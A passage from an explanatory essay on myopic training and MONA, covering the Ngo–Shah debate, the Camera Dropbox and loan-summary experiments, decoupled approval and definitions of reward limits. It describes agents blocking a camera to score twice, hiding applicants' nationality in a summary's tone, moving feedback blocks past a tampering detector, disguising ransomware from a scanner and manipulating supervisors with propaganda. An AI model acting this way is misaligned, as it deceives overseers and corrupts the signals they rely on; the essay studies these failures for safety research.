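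Ngo thinks this is a severe handicap for a capable agent. The supervisor has to foresee every mechanism she wants the agent to learn to use, so she needs to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A simple program could supply its reward by checking who had won. Training it on approval would have required somebody to understand the advantages of each move before AlphaGo learned to play it. Ngo estimates this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

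MONA's designers concede much of this. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, with MONA. But they add that the move was good because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward might be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or could be exploiting the mistake, and people may not be able to tell which. AlphaGo therefore shows how much the limit can reduce performance in a game where it had almost nothing to protect against.

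Ngo narrowed the argument. Nobody can wait decades for the results of a plan, so very long projects require prediction under any training method. If learning algorithms are very bad at tracing a late reward back to the actions that earned it, an evaluator who does this for them would be more valuable. The handicap is also smaller for an agent that only proposes ideas, such as scientific theories. But he expected almost all ordinary training to take place in simulation, where developers can easily let events play out. They could also reward a deployed agent a week or a month after it acted.

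Shah accepted that having to predict results is a handicap, but replied that if people don't do it, the agent will, and people can't yet trust an agent to choose what they would consider good. Carlsmith thinks that training models towards long-term goals makes them more likely to scheme for power, and that much useful work may not require such training. If he is right, the disadvantage Ngo describes mainly affects long projects that developers can't break into shorter tasks.

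### A novel written one paragraph at a time

The limits would still be worthwhile if they gave enough protection. Ngo first argues that they don't by using the conversion described earlier, which turns any approval signal into a long-term reward with the same best actions. He notes that the conversion assumes the agent can't influence its own training. The remaining case for myopia is therefore that it discourages agents from interfering with the training code or with the people who supply the feedback.

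Ngo grants that myopia matters for code tampering. If an agent could overwrite its reward with a huge number, ordinary training would reinforce every step that led to the opportunity, whereas myopic training would reinforce only the tampering. But he doubts that an agent exploring at random would find such an opportunity if developers took basic precautions. He thinks an agent that does find one was probably looking for it, and that the important question is how it came to want to. He calls this line of thought very speculative.

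An agent can much more easily stumble on ways of manipulating people. A little manipulation earns a little more reward, so training reinforces it and the agent does it more. Ngo finds this argument for myopia somewhat persuasive, but he replies that a supervisor good enough to train a capable agent will be open to manipulation anyway, giving the example of an agent that writes novels.

The developers want a bestseller. They let the agent write only one paragraph at a time because they assume it can't manipulate anyone in a single paragraph. The agent plans N paragraphs that together make a good novel and contain a lot of pro-AI propaganda. The supervisor sees only the first. To judge how good an opening it is, she has to predict the other N − 1 paragraphs. If she predicts them well, her prediction contains the propaganda, which influences her even though the agent hasn't written it yet. She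 gives the opening slightly more approval than it deserves, and training reinforces the agent's habit of making plans that manipulate her.

She might try to predict only that propaganda is coming, without imagining its content. Ngo replies that she then couldn't tell whether the propaganda would help the book sell. To find out, she would have to analyse it closely enough to understand its effects. She also can't just avoid the passages that would manipulate her, because if she could identify them in advance, she wouldn't need myopic training.

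Her predictions might instead be too rough to reproduce the propaganda. But then she can't reward any other plan that depends on equally fine detail. If she wants the agent to build a rocket, she has to approve of making particular nuts and bolts months before the rocket needs them. Ngo thinks engineering generally requires more precision than persuasion. So it seems unlikely to him that a supervisor could foresee enough to train a rocket builder but too little to be taken in by the propaganda.

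This argument works best against a supervisor who judges an action by forecasting what the agent will do next. Under the stricter of MONA's two standards, she would instead predict the remaining paragraphs as she would write them herself. Those would contain none of the agent's propaganda, but the agent could learn to write only books that she could finish. Under the looser standard, she assumes that the agent will continue, so Ngo's problem remains. However, he does not show that predicting a persuasive passage affects someone as strongly as reading it.

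Evan Hubinger raised another exception. Suppose an overseer writes her own answer to each question, and training scores the agent on how closely its answer matches hers. She doesn't have to work out where the agent's plan would lead, so she has no reason to imagine its later outputs. Ngo accepted the point but doubted that agents trained by imitation could compete with those trained in other ways.

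### Waiting until the run is over

Some of the drawbacks disappear if the supervisor may watch what happens before she rates an action. Shah pointed out that the supervisor could let the agent complete a whole trajectory, meaning its full run of actions and their results, and then approve each action separately. Ngo calls this semi-myopia. The discount factor is still zero, because no action receives credit for a later action's score, but the supervisor can read the reply before she rates the email. The change is easy to make because most modern algorithms already wait until they have collected a full trajectory, or a long stretch of one, before they use the rewards.

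Semi-myopia avoids the drawbacks of stricter limits but also gives up protection. Suppose an agent sends its supervisor three progress reports. It introduces a misleading measure of success in the first two, then uses that measure in the third to claim a success it hasn't achieved.

- In ordinary training without discounting, the supervisor gives the third report a reward of 10, and training credits all three reports with 10.
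- In strictly myopic training, she rates each report when it arrives. She sees no point in the first two and gives them 0.
- In semi-myopic training, she looks back from the supposed triumph, sees that the first two reports made it possible, and approves of all three.

In the semi-myopic case, the supervisor works out herself the same credit that the ordinary algorithm would have assigned, so the agent learns the same manipulation. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over N actions shouldn't wait N actions before evaluating them. Ngo answered that stopping the trajectory early isn't enough either, because a supervisor who predicts the rest of it can be misled by her prediction, as with the novel.

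Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a question of outcome dependence, meaning how much the evaluator bases the reward on what happened after the action. In their safest arrangement, the evaluator only predicts how she would finish the task. With more outcome dependence, she finishes it in a realistic simulator and bases her approval on the score. With still more, she has the agent finish it in the simulator, which gives the agent nearly the same incentives as ordinary training, except for tricks that rely on something the simulator leaves out. At the extreme, she plays out the whole task in the real world and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method offers no benefit. Semi-myopia can come close to this extreme, depending on how she turns what she saw into approval.

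The researchers tested an intermediate arrangement on the loan task, in which an agent summarises an application for a later decision and must not reveal the applicant's nationality. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The reward for that decision then served as the approval for the summary. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, because the frozen copy took the second step. The agent still learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which influenced the frozen copy's decisions. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the decisions changed too. A discount factor of zero therefore didn't prevent the hack once approval depended on an observed result.

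### Mistakes in rewards and mistakes in approval

Shah defends myopic training mainly by arguing, much as Christiano does for approval-directed agents, that people's mistakes do less damage when they approve actions than when they specify rewards. A small error in a reward function can give an agent an incentive to cause a catastrophe, because an agent that pursues almost any simple reward far enough does better by gaining resources and preventing people from switching it off. An agent trained on approval has no such incentive unless the evaluator approves of those steps.

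Shah cited a well-known case where an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Someone judging its actions would not have approved of this. Shah conceded that a person assigning rewards by hand might have stopped it too. The claim then becomes that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards, perhaps because they aren't used to thinking in terms of rewards.

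Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If it gets a point for each berry, it has reason to seek power, since power would help it collect more. Suppose instead that a supervisor approves of each action to the extent that she expects it to lead to more berries. If she predicts correctly, the agent learns to seek power for the same reason. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo responded that a person who assigns rewards can penalise this too, provided she is equally able to notice it. He added that an approval signal that ignores the consequences of actions may be safe, but it won't train an agent to do anything difficult.

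Alex Turner, who also took part, thought approval would still be safer because a dangerous plan needs many separate judgments to fit together. Ngo replied that the judgments aren't separate, because the same supervisor makes all of them by asking whether each action leads towards something valuable, and gaining power usually does. Turner also observed that an agent can manipulate its supervisor without seeking power, so showing that approval rewards manipulation doesn't show that it rewards power-seeking.

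MONA's main loan experiment later made it easier to examine Ngo's proviso about noticing. The same monitor checked both kinds of agent, but only the one with ordinary training learned to pass hints that the monitor missed, so equal monitoring doesn't guarantee equal results.

Farquhar and colleagues describe how this might happen outside the laboratory. An agent trained to make money on a computer discovers that it can email people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. A scanner on outgoing code catches the ransomware. If developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA it has no such incentive, because compressing the code doesn't make the step look more useful to the evaluator. This answers Ngo well when the evaluator fails to foresee the trick, but not in the example of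 the novel, where she foresees the later paragraphs and they mislead her.

### An evaluator stronger than the agent

Ngo's objection about the burden these limits impose assumes that a very capable agent needs an even more capable evaluator. Shah accepts this and proposes to build one with methods that combine people and AI systems. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by dividing them into easier ones for copies of the current model, and the combined answers help train the next model. In debate, two models argue in front of a judge. Shah suggests thinking of the judge and one debater together as the overseer of the other debater.

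Such an overseer would be too slow to do the work itself, so it would train a faster agent. That agent could become more capable than any human while remaining less capable than the overseer. It could still surprise people with new strategies, as long as the overseer would have come up with them too. If an agent becomes more capable than its overseer, Shah expects myopic training to be little or no better than ordinary training.

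Ngo also asked why a stronger supervisor should give approval to single actions when it could give rewards to a far-sighted agent. Even a very capable supervisor will sometimes find that an earlier judgment was wrong, and later rewards let it correct the mistake. They might also let it put less effort into each judgment, which matters because he expects evaluation to use far more resources than any other part of amplification. He expects judges in debates about what an agent should do to benefit greatly from seeing how the agent's earlier actions turned out.

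By the end, Shah and Ngo both accepted the conversion between approval and reward. They also agreed that evaluators who can't see results are at a disadvantage, and that myopic training need not produce a model that thinks short-sightedly. Shah suggested that their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences are, and Ngo broadly agreed.

Ngo thinks people naturally judge actions by their outcomes. An evaluator who approves actions by imagining their results and rating them would do better to look at the real results. Shah thinks people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new. For example, most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five, and Shah doubts that they do so by comparing outcomes. If evaluators can also judge an agent's actions without comparing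 outcomes, their approval can contain guidance that a score for results would leave out.

Ngo challenged defenders of myopia to explain how they would train an agent to superhuman skill at something like Go without judging outcomes. He mentioned the possibility of rewarding good steps of reasoning regardless of where they lead, though he thinks this would be very hard. He would still add some myopic supervision to a training process that is mostly far-sighted.

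### The trade-off in a small grid

The Camera Dropbox experiment gives the clearest measurements of how safety and performance change with the length of the agent's horizon and the quality of the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues built a grid game, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera at the other end of the bottom row ends the episode if it detects a box entering the hole. The designers want the agent to deliver only one box, but it can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view.

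If the agent delivers one box in 5 steps, it earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points. If it blocks the camera and delivers both boxes in 20 steps, it earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 points. Ordinary training therefore favours the hack whenever the agent can plan far enough ahead to carry it out.

To produce the approval signal, the researchers wrote a second reward that subtracts a point for every box after the first. They computed the best policy for this reward and approved each action according to the score this policy would earn, on average, afterwards. With this exact approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead learned to deliver a single box. The agent became more likely to block the camera as the researchers lengthened its horizon.

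They then added random noise to the approval. The one-step agent failed more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find a horizon at which the agent performed well and didn't hack. When they removed the approval altogether, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided the hack better than an agent whose approval had very heavy noise, with a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as the value of a box.

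How far ahead an agent can safely look depends on how complicated the hack is. In another version, the grid had four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning the hack. Outside an experiment, developers won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautiously short horizon and accept the loss of performance.

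Another test showed that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the hack. The researchers used MONA to train a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. The network unlearned the hack and learned to deliver one box in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task.

These results support the claim that a short horizon prevents multi-step hacking, but they are less relevant to Ngo's two objections. The approval values came from a complete solution to the task. A computer can work one out for a tiny grid, but nobody has one for the tasks that worry Ngo. The values were also fixed, so the agent had no evaluator to manipulate. The noise was random, whereas a person who misunderstands something is likely to repeat the same mistake, and an agent can learn to exploit that.

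### When a model has to learn the approval

Heath's learned-approval experiment, published in March 2026, used the same grid and started from the neural-network results that MONA's designers had released. Heath took the figures for ordinary training and exact approval from those results without retraining the networks, so these figures confirm what the original experiment found but do not independently replicate it.

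| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Delivered one box as intended | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple statistical models on sampled moments from earlier runs. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the models learned from 512 examples and the agent looked one step ahead.

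The agent's average true score in that run was −0.363. An agent that wanders for all 50 steps of an episode and delivers nothing scores −0.5, so −0.363 is close to what one would expect from an agent that usually runs out of time.

Heath's runs with learned approval lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The best one lasted 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes. With more training, the agent might have learned to deliver one box nearly every time, or it might have found a weakness in the learned approval and started blocking the camera. The runs were too short to show which would have happened. They also don't show that MONA prevented hacking, because, as Heath acknowledges, the approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent.

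Most configurations were also run only once, so the 11.9 per cent could change noticeably with a different random seed. The second statistical model had to be trained on examples of hacking, so somebody already knew what the hack looked like. MONA is meant to work against hacks that nobody can recognise. A fairer test would train the approval model without labelled hacks, then run the agent for about a million steps with several seeds. Heath lists longer training and repeated runs as future work.

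## Whether a limit on consequences can be defined

Ngo and Shah disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating where it will lead. The same difficulty arises in defining exactly what it means for a reward not to depend on consequences. A reward can depend on what happened after an action or on someone's forecast of what will happen, and a rule that excludes one may allow the other.

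### Goals about outputs and goals about the world

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published the scheme of weights described earlier, in which each decision counts some rewards and ignores others. Evan Hubinger replied that an agent could count only its next reward and still be dangerous, depending on what its goal is about. An agent with a goal about the state of the world has a reason to change the world, and one with a goal about its own experience might gather resources to simulate itself having that experience. Hubinger wanted a goal that depends only on the agent's output, not on the output's effects.

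Demski answered that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs. If an agent's goal is to own as much land as possible, its designer can work out how much land each possible message is expected to bring and make that number the message's score. The agent then has a goal about messages and behaves exactly as before. This is the same construction as rewarding a myopic agent with Q-values.

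Demski assumed that Hubinger had some sufficiently simple goal in mind. Hubinger had almost written "simple", but decided that the real test was whether the score is calculated from the output's consequences. This test is hard to apply because two evaluators could give every action the same rating, one by forecasting results and the other by following a code of professional conduct. Only the forecaster uses consequences, but nobody could tell from the ratings which evaluator was which.

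The commenter Ofer added that "output" has two meanings. It can mean a physical state, such as the charges in certain memory cells. A goal about those cells is a goal about the world, and an agent could pursue it by changing the memory through some other means. "Output" can also mean the value a program returns as a matter of mathematics, just as 7 + 5 is 12 whatever a broken calculator displays. Tampering with hardware can't change an output in this sense. Ofer thought Hubinger's proposal needed the mathematical meaning.

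*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) develops these distinctions formally. It draws a boundary between an agent and its environment and describes goals about actions, observations, the agent's internal states or the environment. Twitch-bot, an imaginary agent that cares only about twitching, has a goal purely about actions. It is indifferent to consequences, but it is also useless. To make such an agent useful, someone has to decide which actions should score highly, and people usually do this by thinking about consequences.

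The essay also considers goals about the agent's decision rule, the function that turns its internal state into an action. An agent that picks whichever action gets the most human approval has a reason to tamper with the human, but an agent that implements the decision rule people would approve of most has no direct reason to, because people would disapprove of a rule that openly manipulates them. It might still implement a rule that only looks safe. For any agent with a goal about its decision rule, the essay constructs a short-sighted agent that behaves identically but has a goal about actions and internal states, so an observer can't tell from behavior which kind of agent it is.

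### Four rules and four test cases

Designers control the reward more directly than the agent's goal. They can state a limit on the reward in at least four ways. In what follows, s is the situation before the agent acts and a is its action.

- The timing rule sets a cut-off time. The reward for an action may use only information that exists by then.
- The input rule requires the reward to be a function r(s, a). No later state may appear among its inputs.
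- The path rule uses a causal diagram. No chain of arrows may run from the action through the outside world to the reward, so the action may affect its score only by going straight to the scorer.
- The erasure rule pays a reward only in the event E that nobody but the scorer receives the action. Everything else that enters the score, written Y, must then have the same probabilities whatever the action is: P(Y | E, a) = P(Y | E) for every a.

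The erasure rule extends the condition that protects a counterfactual oracle to any action that operators can hide.

Four cases show how the rules differ. In the first, the reward is a Q-value calculated before the agent started. In the second, which is only an illustration, an AI runs a listed company and its reward for the day is the closing share price. In the third, a forecast comes true because people read it. In the fourth, an evaluator rates an action highly because the action itself persuades her.

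| Rule | Q-value calculated beforehand | Closing share price | Self-fulfilling forecast | Persuaded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, with the cut-off at the close of trading | Allows | Allows | Allows, if it comes true by the close | Allows |
| Input | Allows | Excludes the price, allows its expected value | Excludes the outcome, allows the expected score | Allows |
| Path | Allows | Excludes | Excludes | Depends on whether the evaluator is part of the outside world |
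| Erasure | Allows | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes, along with every evaluator who sees the action |

All four rules allow the Q-value, so none of them resolves the problem Demski raised. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on ratings based on Q-values. The agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world. Small apples were worth 1 point. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor, and taking it ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small apples first. The researchers took Q-values from a far-sighted agent and rated each action by how far its Q-value exceeded the average for the available actions. The best agent trained on these ratings had a discount factor of zero, yet it averaged 13.7 points, compared with 14.8 for the far-sighted agent.

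The timing rule excludes little, as the share price example shows. Today's price reflects what traders expect the company to earn for years to come, so a plan for the next decade can raise the AI's reward today. So can a misleading announcement, if traders believe it. A designer could move the cut-off to the moment of the action, but this would also exclude harmless rewards based on immediate results, such as a point for writing a program that runs.

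The input rule excludes even less, because it restricts only how the reward is written. The designer can replace the actual closing price with its expected value given s and a. This expected value depends only on s and a, so the rule allows it, and the actions that maximise it are the same as those that maximised the expected price before.

The toy market from the discussion of oracles shows the same thing. When an oracle publishes a forecast o for company 20, the profit becomes 4.2 + 0.6o and the oracle loses the square of its error. The loss is therefore

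(4.2 + 0.6o − o)² = (4.2 − 0.4o)²

This formula contains only the forecast, so it passes the input rule. It still favours the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, where the loss is zero. The timing rule doesn't help either, because any cut-off late enough for the scorer to see the profit also leaves time for readers to change it. The path rule excludes the forecast's effect on the profit through its readers. The erasure rule leads the oracle to forecast 6.

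The hardest case for the path rule is an evaluator who is persuaded by an action. The rule permits persuasion if her mind counts as part of the scorer, but if her mind counts as part of the outside world, the rule forbids her to approve of anything she has read about. As a compromise, MONA's causal diagram lets the action affect approval through the state it immediately produces, but not through any later state. The erasure rule is stricter and excludes any evaluator who sees the action before scoring it. It still allows a person to write her own answer without seeing the agent's, so that an automatic scorer can compare the two, as in the imitation training that Hubinger raised with Ngo.

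### Ignoring an influence without removing it

Demski suggested another approach in *Partial Agency* (2019). An action can affect a score through two channels, one that the designers regard as legitimate and one that they don't. Training can optimise through the legitimate channel and treat the other as fixed, even though the action still affects the score through both. Programmers call this a stop-gradient because it stops the learning signal from passing back through part of the calculation.

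A forecast should become accurate by adjusting to the facts, not by changing them. In the toy market, a learner with a stop-gradient publishes a forecast of 6 and sees a profit of 7.8. It treats 7.8 as fixed and raises its forecast. If it keeps doing this, it reaches the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, even though it gets no credit for influencing the market. Only removing the influence, as erasure does, produces a forecast of 6.

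Ignoring a forecast's influence on the outcome matters more when several forecasts would confirm themselves. In the founder's startup example, a self-confirming forecast of 0.5 would score worse than one of 0.1 or 0.9, so a predictor credited for its influence has a reason to move from 0.5 to either. A learner that treats the outcome as given has no reason to move, since 0.5 is already correct. Hubinger acknowledged that a goal about outputs would still permit self-fulfilling prophecies, but wasn't very concerned about them as long as no deceptive system was choosing which one to fulfil.

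### Six ways to construct approval

The four rules treat dependence on consequences as something that a reward either has or lacks. Farquhar and colleagues instead arrange methods of constructing MONA's approval along a scale. Suppose an agent has drafted the first email in a negotiation and the evaluator has to rate it. In roughly decreasing order of safety, she could:

1. Predict how she would finish the negotiation herself, and approve the email if it would help her.
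2. Predict how useful the email will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.
3. Put either of these questions to a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. Finish the negotiation herself, in a realistic simulator or in reality, and base her approval on the result.
5. Have the agent finish it in a simulator, and base her approval on that result.
6. Let the whole negotiation run in reality, then repeat the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning.

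A prediction market raises the same problem as the share price. It satisfies a timing rule because nobody has to wait for the negotiation to end, but its price may respond to features of the email that the evaluator doesn't understand. The MONA paper allows prediction markets as a source of approval. Three months after publishing it, Farquhar and colleagues took the stricter position that the evaluator shouldn't use a highly accurate predictor to find out what will happen and then rate whether she likes it, because this would restore the incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

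In the fourth and fifth methods, the evaluator sees a result that may occur only inside a simulator. A narrow version of the path rule would permit this, because nothing in the outside world has reacted to the email. The loan experiment shows why that version is too weak.

### When a frozen model supplied the approval

In the loan task, MONA prevented hidden signals about nationality as long as the approval came from a model that read and rated each summary. The signals returned, hidden in the summary's tone, when the approval was instead the reward for a decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary.

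The tone can be subtle, as in one transcript from the researchers' ordinary training. A teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, leaving $355. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary referred to her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the summary included a warning that such a small margin "needs careful consideration".

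Suppose the frozen copy accepts 80 per cent of favourable-sounding summaries and 20 per cent of unfavourable ones. In the data, the correct decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. If the agent writes favourable-sounding summaries for Welsh applicants and unfavourable ones for English applicants, the frozen copy decides correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without information about nationality, the best possible average is 0.4. The new approval therefore reinforces matching tone to nationality, even though another model makes the decision.

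This arrangement satisfied the timing rule and the input rule. The frozen copy could finish before the agent took its second step, and the correct answer was in the data before the agent wrote anything. No bank had to lend money, so nothing happened in the outside world. The important change was that approval now depended on whether a decision matched the correct answer. The model that rated summaries used only the text it was given, but the new approval also carried information about nationality that no evaluator had deliberately rewarded.

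A path rule that excludes this hack must therefore treat simulated events like real ones. It has to forbid any chain in which something acts on the agent's output and the result feeds into the reward. Under this rule, the evaluator may think about what would happen next but may not test it, even in a simulation.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Farquhar and colleagues describe their frozen-model arrangement as conceptually related to decoupled approval, a method that Uesato and colleagues introduced with their apple-collecting agents. Decoupled approval addresses actions that interfere with their own ratings. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues describe it as closely related to approval-directed agents and counterfactual oracles.

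In ordinary approval training, the agent takes an action and receives a rating for it. If the action tampers with the rating system, the agent receives the altered rating and learns to tamper again. To prevent this, the agent could describe each action to a person and wait for her rating before carrying it out, but she would have to respond at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait by having the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy, carry out one, and ask for a rating of the other. Training uses the rating only to adjust how often the agent chooses the action it asked about.

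Call the action in the question k, and the state produced by the action actually taken s′. Uesato and colleagues assume that the agent observes

true rating of k + c(s′)

where c(s′) is the effect of any tampering. This effect can depend on what the agent did, but not on what it asked about.

Suppose the agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary approval training, working earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so the agent learns to press. Now suppose it uses decoupled approval and currently presses the button half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the rating, whichever action the agent asks about. The average rating is 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about pressing. The difference is 1, as it would be without tampering, so the agent learns to work. Uesato and colleagues prove that the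 expected update to the policy is the same as it would be if nobody could tamper. The evaluator doesn't need to recognise the tampering or know that it is possible.

The researchers tested this with the apple-collecting agents. Each agent received its feedback as a number, represented by the distance between two blocks in the simulated world, and could change that number by pushing or throwing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

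| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Far-sighted agent with direct access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

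The approval agents without decoupling tampered when they came across the blocks while collecting apples, but they didn't go looking for them. Because their discount factor was zero, they had no reason to create opportunities to tamper, though they still had a reason to take any that arose. Decoupling reduced the tampering further. With the policy-gradient method, tampering fell to the rate of the far-sighted agent, which gained nothing from moving the blocks. The agent penalised for detected tampering learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

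These results support decoupling as a defense against a physical kind of tampering. They don't show whether it works against persuasion, because the ratings came from a fixed network that no message could influence.

### An evaluator who has to know what she is judging

The assumption about c(s′) is stronger than it looks, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it often won't hold in the real world. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, though, because no method could learn from the ratings if, for example, tampering replaced them all with the same number.

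In the button example, suppose that pressing adds 10 only when the agent has asked about pressing. If the agent presses with probability p, pressing has an average rating of 10p and working still has a rating of 1, so training favours pressing whenever p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still avoid tampering if the agent rarely chooses self-aggrandizing actions, and the example fits this. An agent that starts out pressing 5 per cent of the time learns to stop, but one that starts at 20 per cent learns to press more.

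An agent can persuade its evaluator without carrying out the action. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that a person has to learn something about an action before she can approve of it, and that anything she learns changes her state of mind. Perfect decoupling is therefore impossible when the evaluator is a person. A designer can, however, give her the information in a less coercive form, such as a neutral summary in place of the agent's own words.

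That choice has drawbacks. Reading all of Ngo's imagined propaganda novel may win her over, but seeing only an outline leaves her less able to predict what publishing the book would do. If she rejects whatever she can't assess, the agent can take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain. Decoupling adds another difficulty, because she has to rate actions the agent never took and imagine results she will never see.

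*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes limiting which effects an agent considers when it plans. Before each decision, an LCDT agent edits its causal model, removing the last link in every path, direct or indirect, from that decision to another agent's decision or to a later decision of its own. It then believes that nothing it does will affect what an evaluator decides, so it has no reason to deceive her.

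If the agent's reward depends on a person's approval, it also has no reason to please her, because it thinks all its actions will earn the same approval. The essay acknowledges that such an agent couldn't even ask somebody to open a door, and therefore suggests using it mainly to simulate people's answers. A commenter objected that almost everything an agent does changes somebody else's options, so an agent that consistently believed it influenced no other agents would have to believe it influenced nothing.

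The protection also depends on which parts of the agent's model are labelled as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of mechanical parts with no such label, no link is removed and the agent can plan to deceive that person. The path rule has the same weakness, because someone has to decide whether the evaluator belongs to the outside world or to the scorer.

### Where the line is sharp

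The erasure rule defines the limit most precisely, but it applies only where the operators can hide the agent's output and score it against something obtained independently. They can do this for forecasts and imitations of human answers, but not for an agent whose job is to send emails or run a company, because hiding its actions would prevent it from doing the job.

The timing rule is also precise, and an auditor can check it from a log. It reliably excludes later events, but little else. The input rule fails as a separate definition because a designer can rewrite any expected reward to satisfy it. The path rule is the most useful for agents that act in the world. It becomes exact once someone has drawn the diagram and decided which reactions count as part of the scoring, though people can reasonably disagree about which ones should count.

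When an AI's reward is human approval, one part of the limit is exact and the other is a matter of degree. Designers can make a rating completely independent of how later events turn out, holding fixed what the evaluator knows, by having her submit it before those events occur. Her rating may also depend on how the action is worded, even when the facts she learns are the same. Designers can reduce this effect, but they can't expect to eliminate it while she still has to understand what she is rating.

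None of these rules produces a reward that doesn't depend on consequences at all, as Hubinger wants, because an evaluator can always factor her predictions into her rating. The rules can limit whose predictions affect the reward and whether later events may correct those predictions.

Researchers have barely begun to measure what happens between the ends of Farquhar and colleagues' scale. Heath built software to compare several kinds of approval in the Camera Dropbox game, including exact approval, exact approval with random noise, deliberately mistaken approval and approval learned from examples. Heath interprets the MONA paper as predicting that safety falls steadily as approval depends more on outcomes, but the runs with learned approval were too short to test this prediction. The order of the list may also not hold in every case. A prediction market comes before a simulated run, but traders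 might reward a hidden signal that the evaluator, finishing the task herself, would never notice or act on.

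## Whether the trained model would share the limit

Every rule for limiting a reward applies to training, but the trained model may learn to pursue something other than the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, but nobody could have told the difference from its behaviour in training.

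Likewise, myopic training need not produce myopic cognition, in which the trained model does not choose actions for their long-term consequences. Ngo and Shah agreed on this.

Training on approval shows why a model might not share the limit. Suppose a programmer rates each change to an app by how many users she expects it to attract over the next year. A model that learns to forecast user numbers will find changes she likes, so myopic training reinforces the forecasting. The finished model might choose a change because it will attract users next year, because she will approve of it today, or because it resembles changes that did well before. All three motives can lead to the same reward in training. But the aim of attracting users next year, unlike the aim of getting only today's approval, gives the model a reason to stop her from withdrawing the app.

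*Open Problems with Myopia* draws the same distinction and acknowledges that it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is. Short-sightedness also would not make a model safe in every respect. In one of the essay's examples, a model that tries to imitate people observes somebody buying paperclips, infers that people generally acquire them, and starts turning the universe into paperclips.

### An oracle that must ignore its own influence

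Wei Dai ran into this problem with the counterfactual oracle, which might find a way to change the label even if nobody reads its answer. Dai concluded that designers need an oracle that reduces its real error while acting as if it did not influence the label, even when it does.

Suppose an oracle forecasts that a weather station will record 20 degrees tomorrow, and it finds a way to interfere with the thermometer. If its only goal is to minimize its error, it has an incentive to make the thermometer read 20. A safe oracle would leave the thermometer alone, even though it can predict that interfering would make its forecast more accurate. If the thermometer is out of reach during training, both oracles give the same forecasts and get the same scores.

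Dai called the safe oracle a rather unnatural kind of agent. LCDT specifies a similar agent by deleting links from the agent's causal model, but it applies only when designers can write the agent's planning procedure.

### Gradient descent or simplicity

Evan Hubinger thought that ordinary training could produce a far-sighted model even if nobody selected for success across episodes, because far-sighted models might be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai doubted that this would happen with gradient descent. A far-sighted model presumably has some parameters that control how far ahead it looks. If giving weight to later episodes worsens its performance in the current one, gradient descent should keep adjusting those parameters until that weight is gone.

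Hubinger replied that the discount factor applies to steps within an episode, and that reinforcement learning has no separate discount factor between episodes. Suppose a model has learned to multiply a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay, and its episodes last ten steps. The simplest way to value a reward at an eleventh step is to multiply by 0.9 again. The model would need an extra rule about where episodes end to value it at zero. Hubinger expected models to keep discounting in the same way past the end of an episode when that boundary is messy, as it is for an agent in the real world whose actions in one episode affect the next.

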